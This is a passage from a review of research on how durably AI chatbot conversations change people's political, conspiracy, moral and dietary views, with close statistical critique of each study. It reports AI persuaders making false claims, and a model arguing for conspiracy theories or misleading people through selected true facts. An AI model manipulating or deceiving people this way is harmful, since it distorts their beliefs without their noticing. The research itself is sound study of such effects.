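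In late summer 2024, about 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*). Harris voters who talked with a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost 4 points toward him on a 100-point scale, and Trump voters who talked with a pro-Harris chatbot moved about 2.3 points toward her, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. More than a month later, 84% of the participants answered again. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that roughly a third of the effect persisted.

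That third is a regression coefficient, not a retention share in the sense used so far. Lin and colleagues pooled all participants, whichever candidate the chatbot had argued for, and used the change in each person's rating during the conversation to predict the change remaining a month later. The coefficient was 0.34, so someone whose rating had moved 10 points further than another person's during the chat had, on average, moved 3.4 points further by follow-up. Lin and colleagues preferred this method to comparing the two groups because small effects are hard to detect once they have shrunk. In their simulations, the coefficient was statistically significant in 85% of cases, compared with 41% for the group comparison.

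The coefficient can be well above zero even when nobody has been persuaded. Suppose a woman's usual rating is 62 and the chatbot has no effect on her. Because people's answers vary at random, she answers 60 before the conversation and 64 after it. A month later the best guess is that she will answer 62, so half of her 4-point "change" appears to have lasted. If all three ratings are equally noisy and each pair correlates at 0.66, as repeated ratings of moral dilemmas did, random variation alone produces a coefficient of about 0.40. With more reliable ratings, the coefficient gets closer to 0.5. Adjusting for the first rating, as Lin and colleagues did, doesn't remove the problem. Their simulations couldn't have revealed it, because the simulated people's first two ratings contained no error of this kind.

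Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is correlational, but argue that little besides the conversation could have changed people's views in the eight minutes between the first two ratings. The short interval makes outside events an unlikely explanation, but people's ratings could still have varied at random.

Comparing the people who heard the case for Harris with those who heard the case for Trump avoids this problem, since wobble affects both groups equally. By that comparison, 26% of the effect on candidate preference remained, which was not significantly different from zero. But a month later, people who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot were still about 3 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her (p = 0.022). The corresponding difference for Trump was 0.04 points. Neither of these comparisons was a planned test, so the study is weak evidence that any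 of the effect lasted, and a quarter is a better guess than a third for the share that did.

### Conspiracy theories after two months

Beliefs about conspiracies seem to stay changed for longer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), a chatbot argued with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average (a rating of 80 would fall to 64), and the effect had not significantly declined two months later.

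*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a change carries over to cases the chatbot never mentioned. The participants suspected a conspiracy behind the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Within days of each event, an AI argued with some of them and discussed an unrelated topic with others, while a third group read a list of known facts. The argument lowered belief by about 7 points compared with the unrelated chat.

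Two months after the first attempt on Trump, another gunman hid on his property and was later charged with attempted assassination. Participants the AI had argued with had about half the odds of saying that the truth about this second incident would be hidden from most people. After the Kirk experiment, 872 participants answered questions about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan. The earlier conversation made no detectable difference to conspiracy beliefs about the shooting (0.5 points, margin of error about 3). It did lower scores on a general measure of conspiracy thinking by 3.3 points, a result that only just reached significance (p = 0.044).

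To conclude that someone's moral principle has changed, one would want to see a lasting change in how they judge new cases. The research on conspiracy beliefs shows how to test for such a change and how easily results can differ between tests.

### Ten months after a conversation with an AI or an expert

The longest follow-up comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Three of their experiments concerned ten UK policy proposals. Each participant was randomly assigned to chat with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, in the control group, an AI that discussed something neutral. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants weren't told whether their partner was a person. They rated their agreement with the proposal before and after the conversation.

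The human persuaders had strong encouragement to do well. All except the randomly recruited online workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Immediate effect (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | 87 | 3 hours of live practice in the tournament | 7.2 |
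| Elite debaters, four of them world champions | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | About 16 hours of paid research, plus practice against the AI | 9.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |

The AI beat every group by 4 to 8 points. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human.

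Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this advantage to the amount of information the AI provided. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable factual claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7). Across 13 combinations of persuader and experiment, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders.

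This is good evidence that the number of claims matters, but it doesn't show why. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might be more likely to include the one point that a particular person cares about. People might also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong without weighing each claim, which the elaboration likelihood model calls the peripheral route. Participants were poor at checking the claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

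In September 2026, the researchers invited all participants back. In the three policy experiments, 2,782 people responded, about 69% of the original participants. Most of the delays were around ten months, but the delay was only about five months for people in the canvasser experiment.

| Persuader | Immediate effect, same conversations | Effect at follow-up | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
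| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

The AI's effect was still detectable, but about one-seventh of it remained. Most of the people who switched sides after talking with the AI had probably switched back.

The table does not establish that persuasion by AI is more durable than persuasion by people. The retention shares are 14% for the AI and 5% for the human persuaders, but even if the immediate effects were known exactly, the AI's share could be anywhere from 3% to 26% and the humans' anywhere from below zero to 26%. Had the humans also kept 14%, their effect at follow-up would have been 1.0 points, which is within the margin of error. The AI's remaining lead of 1.5 points is statistically significant, but it could easily come from the AI's larger immediate effect. Hackenburg and colleagues had thought that the AI's long, rapid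 messages might leave people less room to think of objections, in which case its effects should have faded faster than the humans'. They saw no sign of that, but with margins this wide, they could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, but they reused the statistical models they had preregistered for the immediate effects, which left little room to choose an analysis that gave a favorable result. A bigger concern is that the AI's effect could be as small as 0.4 points, which is close enough to zero that the result needs replicating. Attrition is less of a concern for the comparison between AI and humans, because people returned at similar rates after both and the AI's advantage remained after reweighting and bounding. The 1.9-point estimate comes from the comparison with the neutral chat, to which those checks apply less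 directly.

Hackenburg and colleagues also argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as people telling researchers what they want to hear. That seems right about the 1.9 points that remained, but some of the 11 points that disappeared may have been politeness.

### What ten months suggests about the shape of decay

The two sets of experiments led by Hackenburg allow a rough test of whether persuasion fades at a constant rate. In the 2025 study, about 40% of the effect remained after one month. If every further month also left 40% of what was there before, the share remaining after ten months would be

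0.4<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.0001, or 0.01%

If the effect had decayed at a constant rate, an initial 12.9 points would have shrunk to about a thousandth of a point. The 2026 follow-up found 1.9 points, or 14% of the initial effect. Even the bottom of its confidence interval, 0.4 points, is around 300 times the constant-rate prediction.

A curve that drops quickly and then flattens fits much better. For example, 14% of the effect might last while the other 86% fades, shrinking to 30% of its size each month. That would leave 40% of the effect after one month and 14% after ten. The effects of the newspaper opinion articles hardly changed between ten and thirty days, which also suggests a curve that flattens.

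But the two observations don't show that the curve ever flattens. The remaining share might instead fall to 35% of its previous value with each tenfold increase in the time since the conversation. This also gives 40% after one month and 14% after ten, but after a hundred months, a little over eight years, it gives 5%, while the first curve still gives 14%. That difference matters to someone worried about value lock-in, and no existing follow-up is long enough to show which curve is right.

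This comparison is only illustrative, because nobody measured the same people at one month and at ten months. The 2025 figure comes from GPT-4o and conversations of about nine minutes. The 2026 figure comes from several newer models, longer conversations and a different group of participants, some of whom had discussed several issues. If the effect of the newer conversations faded more slowly at first, with 82% left after one month, a constant rate of decline would fit the ten-month result. An extra survey at one month would have shown whether the rate was constant.

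### Why a corrected fact might outlast a changed policy view

The effect of AI conversations on conspiracy beliefs had not declined significantly after two months, whereas most of the effect on policy views had gone after one month. The studies differ in many ways, and the effect on conspiracy beliefs may have declined somewhat even though the change was not statistically significant. Still, there are reasons to expect effects on conspiracy beliefs to last longer than effects on policy views.

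A factual belief can depend on a single mistake. Someone may think that explosives must have brought down the World Trade Center because burning jet fuel can't melt steel. If a chatbot tells him that steel loses much of its strength long before it melts, he no longer has that reason, for as long as he remembers that there was an answer to it. A view about policy more often depends on weighing many considerations. A tenant may stop supporting rent control after a chatbot tells her that it can discourage building. A year later, she may still believe that it can, but support rent control again because her own rent has gone up twice.

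What people hear afterwards probably also affects how long the change lasts. Most newspapers and teachers will agree with someone who gives up a conspiracy theory, but someone who has changed his mind about immigration goes back to the same party and friends, who will remind him of the arguments for his old view.

The political experiments provide little evidence that addressing each person's own reasons, as the conspiracy conversations did, makes an AI more persuasive, at least immediately. In the 2025 study, giving the AI personal information, such as the participant's stated reasons for their view, added less than half a point to its effect on average. Including facts is also not enough to make a change last. The AI in the 2026 experiments made dozens of factual claims per conversation, and its effect still shrank to a seventh of its initial size. The effect on conspiracy beliefs might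 shrink about as much by ten months, in which case part of the apparent gap in durability comes from the studies' different follow-up periods.

Researchers could test directly for the tenant's pattern by asking at follow-up about both the policy and the facts the AI had supplied. If people still believed the facts but had returned to their old opinion, forgetting the facts would not explain the reversal.

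The same distinction applies to Maria. Her rating might have risen because she learned how factory farms keep hens, or because she gave more weight to an animal's suffering. New knowledge about hens could last as long as the correction of a conspiracy belief. But her verdict on eating meat also depends on how much the suffering matters to her, and there she has the same problem as the tenant, though hers concerns dinner rather than rent.

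### Correcting what the AI said

All these follow-ups measure persistence. The most useful evidence on resistance comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued for or against it.

In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against it, which was not a significant difference. The standard version of GPT-4o did about as well in both directions. However, more people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory (16%) than when it argued in favor (7%).

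The people who had heard the case for the theory then learned from the researchers that the AI had misled them, and in a second conversation an AI rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. With the standard model, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below where it had started.

People learned that they had been deceived and heard the rebuttals at nearly the same time, so we can't tell which of the two lowered their belief in the theory. Admitting the deception also made it fairly obvious which way the researchers expected the rating to go. And the correction may not have erased all of the false claims' influence. In the first experiment, people who heard only the case against their theory ended 12.1 points below their starting level, over 6 points lower than those who were first misled and then corrected. In the second, the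 gap was nearly 10 points. Alternatively, a list of corrections may be less persuasive than a full argument against the theory.

A false belief might be unusually easy to undo because it rests on claims that can be shown to be false. In a later experiment with newer models, corrections left the effect of arguing *against* a conspiracy intact. An AI can also mislead by selecting true statements that support a false conclusion, which leaves fact-checkers less to correct. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it still raised belief in conspiracies, though by 4.6 points instead of about 12.

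A moral conversation may contain even fewer false claims to correct. If a chatbot gives Maria an invented figure for how many sows live in crates, somebody can correct the figure. If it asks whether she would treat a dog that way, there is no false claim to correct, and an opponent has to argue that dogs and pigs are different. We can therefore infer little from Costello and colleagues' result about how Maria's view would hold up against her cousin's arguments. They also gave the correction in the same session as the persuasion, so the study can't show whether a sleeper effect would later restore some of the belief.

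## Follow-ups after AI conversations on moral questions

Few researchers have followed up with people after an AI conversation about right and wrong, and those follow-ups took place one to eighteen weeks later. Lyu and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to testing for a change of moral principle. Their chatbots presented arguments about dilemmas rather than policies.

### Two chatbots with opposite principles

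Lyu and colleagues instructed one version of GPT-4o to argue from moral rules, such as the rule against harming people, and another to argue from outcomes. Participants first judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each one with a randomly assigned chatbot before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone once more. Of the 160 people who signed up, 34 missed a session and the researchers excluded two others, leaving 124. These participants averaged about 49 exchanges with the chatbot.

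The researchers used process dissociation to score rule-based and outcome-based inclinations separately. The scores are standardized, so 0 is the average across all three sessions.

| Inclination and chatbot | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based, chatbot argued from rules (60 people) | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based, chatbot argued from outcomes (64 people) | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
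| Outcome-based, chatbot argued from outcomes (64 people) | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Outcome-based, chatbot argued from rules (60 people) | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |

The gap between the groups in rule-based inclination shrank from *d* = 0.90 to 0.53, and the gap in outcome-based inclination shrank from 0.98 to 0.73, so 59% and 74% of the gaps remained at the follow-up. But people's scores had spread out by then, which lowers *d* even if the difference between the groups' average scores stays the same. The unstandardized gaps shrank from 0.90 to 0.52 and from 0.94 to 0.77, so by that measure 58% and 82% remained.

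With about 60 people in each group, sampling error is large, so the rule-based share could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly 90%, and the outcome-based share anywhere from about half to more than 100%. The decline was 0.23 in the rule-based group and 0.16 in the outcome-based group, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Lyu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that durability depends on the type of principle, because only the rule-based decline was significant (p = 0.017, versus p = 0.116 for the outcome-based decline).

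This experiment had no group without a persuasive chatbot, so we can't tell how far each chatbot moved people. The comparison between the two groups is still sound, since repeating the questions should affect both equally. In the table, nearly all the change in rule-based scores is in the group that talked to the rule-arguing chatbot. But if repeating the dilemmas raises everybody's score by 0.3, that chatbot added only about 0.5, and the other one lowered scores by about 0.35.

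A bigger problem is that the follow-up reused the dilemmas that people had discussed. A participant might remember that she and the chatbot had settled on torturing the bomber and give the same answer two weeks later. Her score for outcome-based inclination would then stay elevated even if she hadn't changed her mind about anything more general. Lyu and colleagues take the two-week persistence as a sign that people internalized the arguments and weren't merely complying, but remembering their earlier answers would produce it too. They could have separated the two explanations by having people discuss ten of the dilemmas and keeping the other ten for the follow-up.

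The repetition involved in having twenty discussions in one session may also have helped the effect last, just as repetition helped the effect of the climate messages last through the first week.

### From dilemmas to policies

Lyu and colleagues' second experiment added a control group, which the first experiment lacked, to judge the dilemmas without a chatbot. Among 274 Americans, the rule-arguing chatbot raised rule-based scores by 0.63 compared with that group, and the outcome-arguing chatbot raised outcome-based scores by 0.61. The rule-arguing chatbot also lowered outcome-based scores by 0.60, an effect that was not significant in the first experiment.

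Participants then imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with each one and how likely they were to vote for it. The chatbots had not mentioned any of these policies. Lyu and colleagues report that the chatbot that argued for rules made people rely more on rules, which reduced their agreement with 10 of the policies and their likelihood of voting for all 11. The largest reduction was 0.52 points, for a policy guaranteeing freedom of choice on abortion.

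These figures are indirect effects, which are weaker evidence than they appear. Researchers calculate them by multiplying the chatbot's effect on rule-based scores by the relationship between those scores and support for the policy. For abortion, the published numbers imply that each extra point of rule-based inclination went with about 0.8 points less support, which gives an indirect effect of about 0.5 points (0.63 × 0.8). Random assignment protects only the estimate of the chatbot's effect on scores from confounding. Religious people may both score higher on rules and oppose abortion, in which case some of the effect attributed to the chatbot would be due to religion. Comparing average support in the chatbot and control groups would avoid this problem.

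It is also odd that support fell for every policy, from restrictions on guns to the torture of terrorists. Lyu and colleagues think that people focused on rules see any new policy as a moral risk and prefer to leave things as they are. They may be right, but the participants had also just spent a session being talked out of harmful acts, and may simply have got into the habit of saying no. They rated the policies right after the dilemmas, so we don't know whether their reluctance lasted until the next day.

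### Chatbots that imitate canvassers

*Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o could change views of transgender people as lastingly as the Miami canvassers had. In November 2024, the study randomly assigned 2,877 Americans to a chat of about six exchanges or to no chat. GPT-4o had instructions to follow the pattern of a canvassing conversation and to base its case on the moral values the person had ranked highest in a questionnaire.

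Support was higher on every measure right after the chat, when 2,681 people were still taking part. A week later, 1,155 answered again. The table gives estimates adjusted for who dropped out.

| Measure | Just after | One week later | Share left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warmth toward transgender people (0 to 100) | 3.9 points | 1.7 points | 43% |
| Agreement with statements about equal rights | 0.088 SD | 0.087 SD | 99% |
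| Willingness to act, such as signing a petition | 0.23 SD | 0.04 SD | 19% |
| All three combined | 0.22 SD | 0.10 SD | 43% |

None of the one-week estimates in the table differs significantly from zero. The shares also don't strictly measure retention, because the immediate effects include participants who didn't return for the follow-up.

The equal rights row covers statements such as that transgender people deserve the same protections as other Americans, which are the closest thing in this experiment to moral beliefs. Agreement with them moved least at first and then hardly faded, while willingness to act did the opposite. If that pattern is real, a chat could leave someone with a slightly different principle but no more inclined to act on it. But the margin of error on the 0.087 runs from about −0.02 to 0.20, so the effect on agreement could have vanished or doubled.

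Dropout is the study's main weakness. During the first session, 12.2% of people assigned to the chat left before the end, compared with 1.5% of the control group. People irritated by the chatbot's message had an obvious reason to leave. Under worst-case assumptions about the missing participants, only the immediate effect on willingness to act stays above zero, and no effect does after a week. The control group also had no conversation, so some of the immediate difference may come from people wanting to please a chatbot that had just asked for their support.

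GPT-4o was supposed to tailor its arguments to each person's values, but in roughly nine chats out of ten it mainly emphasized fairness, whatever the person cared about most. Chats that better matched a person's values were followed by larger immediate gains in warmth, but the match did not predict warmth a week later. Crabtree and colleagues did not randomize how well the chats matched, so even the immediate link is only a correlation.

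A similar experiment on immigration had a better control group. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned 1,108 Americans to talk with an AI about either immigration or smartphones, in conversations with the same structure. The immigration conversation reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations. Five weeks later, during the 2024 election, prejudice was still 2.56 points lower on a 100-point scale (p = 0.005).

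It is unclear what share of the immediate effect the 2.56 points represent. An earlier version of the paper, *Deep canvassing using AI*, puts the effects after five weeks at 30% to 40% of their initial size. But if 2.56 points were 35% of an immediate effect of 0.12 standard deviations, the standard deviation would be about 60 points, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 100. The two versions must therefore rest on different analyses. If the standard deviation were a more ordinary 25 points, the immediate effect would have been 3 points, and most of it would have lasted.

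The transcripts are consistent with what Kalla and Broockman found in door-to-door canvassing. Attitudes changed most in conversations where the AI asked about the person's own experience of immigration, the person said they had none, and the AI told an immigrant's story. Purely informational exchanges did not predict attitude change.

### Four arguments for selling kidneys

The longest follow-up on a moral question comes from a master's thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025). Sheen asked Americans on Mechanical Turk to rate, from 1 to 9, how they felt about a society where people can legally buy and sell kidneys. Most economists favor the idea, but most of the public doesn't. In a chat of about four minutes, GPT-3.5 then argued for legal kidney sales in one of four styles. The control group instead wrote a paragraph explaining their own view.

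Of the 632 people in the first session, 499 (79%) answered after one week, 449 (71%) after seven weeks and 350 (55%) after eighteen. The table shows how far each group had moved from its first rating, in standardized units. The group sizes and the 0.52 are derived from the reported tests.

| Style of argument | People, first session and week 18 | Just after | 1 week | 7 weeks | 18 weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
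| Utilitarian: legal sales save lives | 130, 60 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Deontological: people have a right to decide about their bodies | 122, 70 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Emotional: imagine waiting for a transplant | 115, 69 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Narrative: a story about a woman whose kidneys are failing | 128, 68 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Control | 139, 85 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

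Sheen's seven-week follow-up found no sign in a direct test that narrative and utilitarian arguments had changed people's views by different amounts (p = 0.77). Sheen reports that only the narrative arguments still had an effect, but that effect, which was significant (p = 0.045), was nearly the same size as the utilitarian one, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.08). By eighteen weeks the two effects were about equal and neither was significant. These results are not good grounds for recommending narrative arguments.

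On Haidt's account, vivid appeals should do better than dry arguments after a delay. In Sheen's experiment, the emotional appeals had the weakest initial effect, and the effects of the utilitarian arguments lasted as well as those of the stories. This doesn't support Haidt, but it isn't much evidence against him either, because the groups were small and the chatbot mixed the styles. For example, one sample deontological reply defends personal liberty and then adds the utilitarian point that legal sales would save lives.

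With all four styles combined, the effect compared with the control group was 0.42 standard deviations just after the chat, 0.26 after one week, 0.14 after seven and 0.13 after eighteen. The last two were not significant. (Sheen does find a significant change at eighteen weeks by comparing the persuaded group with its own first ratings, but that comparison leaves out the control group.)

By those figures, 62% of the effect was left after one week and 31% after eighteen. The eighteen-week figure is almost certainly too low, because the test reported alongside it implies an effect of about 0.18, not 0.13. The spread of ratings had also grown, as in Lyu and colleagues' experiment. At eighteen weeks, on the original scale, people who had argued with the chatbot were 0.32 points above their first rating and the control group was 0.04 below, a difference of 0.36 points, compared with about 0.6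 just after the chat. This suggests that roughly 60% of the effect may have lasted four months. But the margin of error on the 0.36 is about half a point, so it is also possible that none of it did.

In a second experiment, GPT-4o argued for either kidney markets or free trade by telling people what their own party or the opposing party thought. Within a week, the effect fell from 0.36 standard deviations to 0.13 and was no longer significant. By then 678 of the 867 participants remained. Sheen also asked them to recall an argument from the chat. Their accuracy was unrelated to how far their views had moved (a correlation of −0.01), while those who said they remembered the chat vividly had moved slightly more (0.12). If careful thought about the arguments made the change last, one would expect people who could repeat an argument to have kept more of it.

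### Are moral views more durable than political ones?

Almost no research measures how long an AI's effect on views about animals, abortion or punishment lasts. Karakaş and Jaeger measured views on meat only during the session, and Lyu and colleagues did the same for abortion. On punishment, the best comparison comes from human canvassers. *Can deep canvassing promote anti-carceral attitudes?* reports that their conversations raised support for reducing the jail population. The effect was still present after a week, but it held up less well after people had seen a counter-message, and after six months.

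| Study | Question | Sample | Follow-up | Share retained | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lyu and colleagues | Rules or outcomes in 20 dilemmas | 124 | 2 weeks | 58% (rules), 82% (outcomes) | Same dilemmas each time |
| Crabtree and colleagues | Transgender rights | 2,681, then 1,155 | 1 week | 19% to 99%, depending on the measure | Uneven dropout |
| Costello and colleagues | Undocumented immigrants | 1,108 | 5 weeks | 30% to 40%, or most of it | Two versions that disagree |
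| Sheen, first experiment | Kidney markets | 632, then 350 | 18 weeks | About 60% in points, 31% in reported *d* | Too few people at week 18 |
| Sheen, second experiment | Kidney markets and free trade | 867, then 678 | 1 week | 36% | Effect no longer significant |
| Teng and colleagues | Wrongness of everyday acts | 53, then 47 | 2 weeks | Unknown for wrongness; overall effect on punishment gone | Regression to the mean |

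For political views, a flattening curve fits both the one-month results of Hackenburg and colleagues and their ten-month follow-up. On that curve, 79% of the effect is left after one week, 63% after two, 35% after five and 15% after eighteen. The moral results fall on both sides of it. Most of the one-week figures are below 79%, Lyu and colleagues' two shares fall on either side of 63%, and the estimates for immigration and for kidney markets at eighteen weeks are at or above the curve. These results don't suggest that changes in moral views last longer or fade faster than changes in political views.

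Sheen's second experiment allows a more direct comparison because it used the same procedure for a morally charged question and an economic one. People's views on kidney markets had shifted by 0.27 standard deviations just after the chat and by 0.23 after a week. For free trade, the shifts were 0.27 and 0.25. The change therefore lasted about equally well on both topics, but these figures measure change from people's own first ratings without subtracting any change in the control group, and a week is a short time.

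Part of the difficulty is deciding which views are moral. People can oppose selling kidneys for practical as well as moral reasons, and neither Sheen nor Crabtree and colleagues asked anything like Skitka's questions about moral conviction. So if changes in moral convictions last while changes in practical opinions fade, their average results wouldn't show the difference.

It is even less clear whether the changed beliefs would resist counterarguments. Lyu and colleagues, Crabtree and colleagues, and Sheen all ran follow-ups, but none of them presented participants with an opposing case between the chat and the follow-up.

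A better test would take a single issue, such as kidney markets, and randomly assign people to hear moral or practical arguments about it. The researchers would record beforehand whose view of the issue is a moral conviction, and at the follow-up they would also ask about cases the chatbot never raised. To reliably detect an effect as small as the 0.36 points in Sheen's data at eighteen weeks, the study would need about 500 people in each group to return, compared with the 85 in Sheen's control group.

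## Testing whether philosophical arguments change what people do

Nearly all the follow-ups so far measure what people say. Behavior needs a separate test, because either belief or behavior can change without the other. Maria might keep her new view and still buy bacon, or she might lose her taste for bacon after hearing about the sow in the crate, without concluding that eating it is wrong.

Researchers can ask people what they have done, ask what they intend to do, or observe what they do. Self-reports are easy to collect, but people misremember and describe themselves too favorably. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) points out that calling oneself a vegetarian is a weaker guide to avoiding meat than one might expect. Intentions are also unreliable, because people can state an intention without acting on it. Observation avoids both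 problems but usually covers only part of a person's life. Campus purchase records, for example, include meals bought on campus but not meals eaten at home.

In a 2006 meta-analysis, the psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions, compared with a control group, and had also measured behavior. Intentions shifted by 0.66 standard deviations and behavior by 0.36, a little over half as much. The gap between intention and behavior can be much wider for eating meat. In the documentary experiments that Rethink Priorities describes, even very large changes in what people intended to eat did not change what they ate.

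### Receipts from a philosophy class

Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer ran an experiment at the University of California, Riverside to test whether students who studied the ethics of eating meat would buy less of it. Singer, a philosopher famous for defending vegetarianism, and Cokelet expected them to buy substantially less. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference, because his own research had found that ethics professors behave much like everyone else.

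The students in the meat group read James Rachels's "The Basic Argument for Vegetarianism", which makes the case against factory-farmed meat that May and Kumar start from. The argument depends largely on the claim that the harm is unnecessary. Rachels argues that people can eat well without meat, so they mainly gain the pleasure of its taste, which doesn't justify so much suffering. The argument doesn't require that animals have rights or matter as much as people do. A student who rejects it has to deny that the animals suffer badly, find a better reason than taste, or argue that one customer's choices make no difference to farms.

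After the reading, students discussed the argument for 50 minutes in small groups led by teaching assistants, and could watch an 11-minute film with footage from factory farms. The control group did the same with an article by Singer on charitable giving. About a week later, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the control group.

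Schwitzgebel and colleagues then obtained campus restaurant receipts for the 495 students who had paid with their student cards. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99, which excluded many snacks and drinks. Before the discussions, 52% of these purchases contained meat in both groups. Afterward, the figure was 45% in the meat group and still 52% in the control group. The researchers read the receipts of the students who bought the least meat afterward and found only one who seemed to have become a vegetarian, so the drop came mostly from many people cutting down a little.

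Students didn't know that anyone would look at their receipts, so a wish to please the researchers probably doesn't explain the result. Chance differences between the groups are harder to rule out, because the researchers could not fully randomize who studied which topic. In the spring they approximated random assignment by filling matched discussion groups in parallel, but two-thirds of the students with receipts took the course in the fall, when ordinary enrollment determined which topic they studied. The teaching assistants also chose which topic to teach, and all who taught the meat material were vegetarians.

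A second measure of conduct showed no difference between the groups. The researchers arranged for every student to get a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, and in each group, 10% of the students who used it bought a vegetarian or vegan item. But only 373 students used the voucher. If the discussions had lowered the odds of choosing meat by as much as the receipts suggest, the groups would have differed by only about 3 percentage points, which is within the margin of error of 6 points.

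The receipts leave it unclear whether the argument worked by changing beliefs. Students who thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical did buy less of it, but the correlation was only −0.13. The correlation between saying they planned to choose other food and buying meat was −0.22. Some of this weakness must come from the data, since each student made only about six of the larger purchases after the discussions, too few to measure a diet well. But Schwitzgebel and colleagues also suggest that the argument could have worked without changing beliefs. A student who already thought eating meat was wrong might finally have made a plan to order something else, and another might have found ham less appetizing.

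### What a film added

In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) tried to separate the effect of the argument from that of the film. In the fall of 2019, 730 students read and discussed Rachels. About half watched the film at the start of the discussion. For the others, the assistants kept the conversation as unemotional as they could. This time most of the assistants ate meat.

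The film made no detectable difference to what students said. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 35% to 51% among students who saw the film and from 37% to 56% among those who didn't. At the end of class, students could anonymously pledge to eat no factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Of those who had seen the film, 36% pledged, compared with 41% of the others.

Their purchases look different. The researchers had receipts for 113 of the students and compared them with receipts from 226 students who were taking none of the three courses.

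| Share of purchases containing meat | $4.99 or more: before | After | All purchases: before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argument and film | 51% | 37% | 30% | 21% |
| Argument without film | 50% | 47% | 30% | 25% |
| Not in the courses | 52% | 53% | 31% | 30% |

Meat purchases seem to have fallen further among students who saw the film. Across all purchases, the drop was about 4 percentage points larger in that group, but the margin of error is more than 6 points and each group had fewer than 60 students. If the difference is real, the footage led students to buy less meat without making them any more willing to condemn eating it, much as Haidt's model would predict of a vivid new intuition.

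The evidence that reading and discussion alone are enough is also thin. The fall from 30% to 25% only just reached significance (p = 0.047), and the fall in larger purchases was not significant. The comparison with students outside the courses wasn't randomized, although the groups had bought meat at nearly the same rate beforehand.

The results weaken one rival explanation of the earlier experiment, that students were copying vegetarian teachers. Meat purchases fell from 28% to 23% among students whose teaching assistants ate meat, and from 30% to 23% among those whose teaching assistants didn't.

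Some students agreed to eat no factory-farmed meat, or to have it at most once a week, for at least the next month. But 32% of their larger purchases after the discussions still contained meat, compared with 47% among students who did not agree.

The receipt data end on January 13, 2020, about ten weeks after the discussions and just after the winter holidays. The researchers had hoped to test for effects lasting a year or more, but the pandemic closed the dining halls. In the 2017 data, too, the drop did not detectably fade over several weeks, though there were too few purchases to detect anything but a large change.

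### A lecture with effects three years later

In *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years* (2023), Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante studied 213 students in economics classes at Occidental College in Los Angeles. Some classes heard a 50-minute guest lecture on meat, and the others served as a control group. The researchers then tracked the students' meals for years, more than 100,000 in all.

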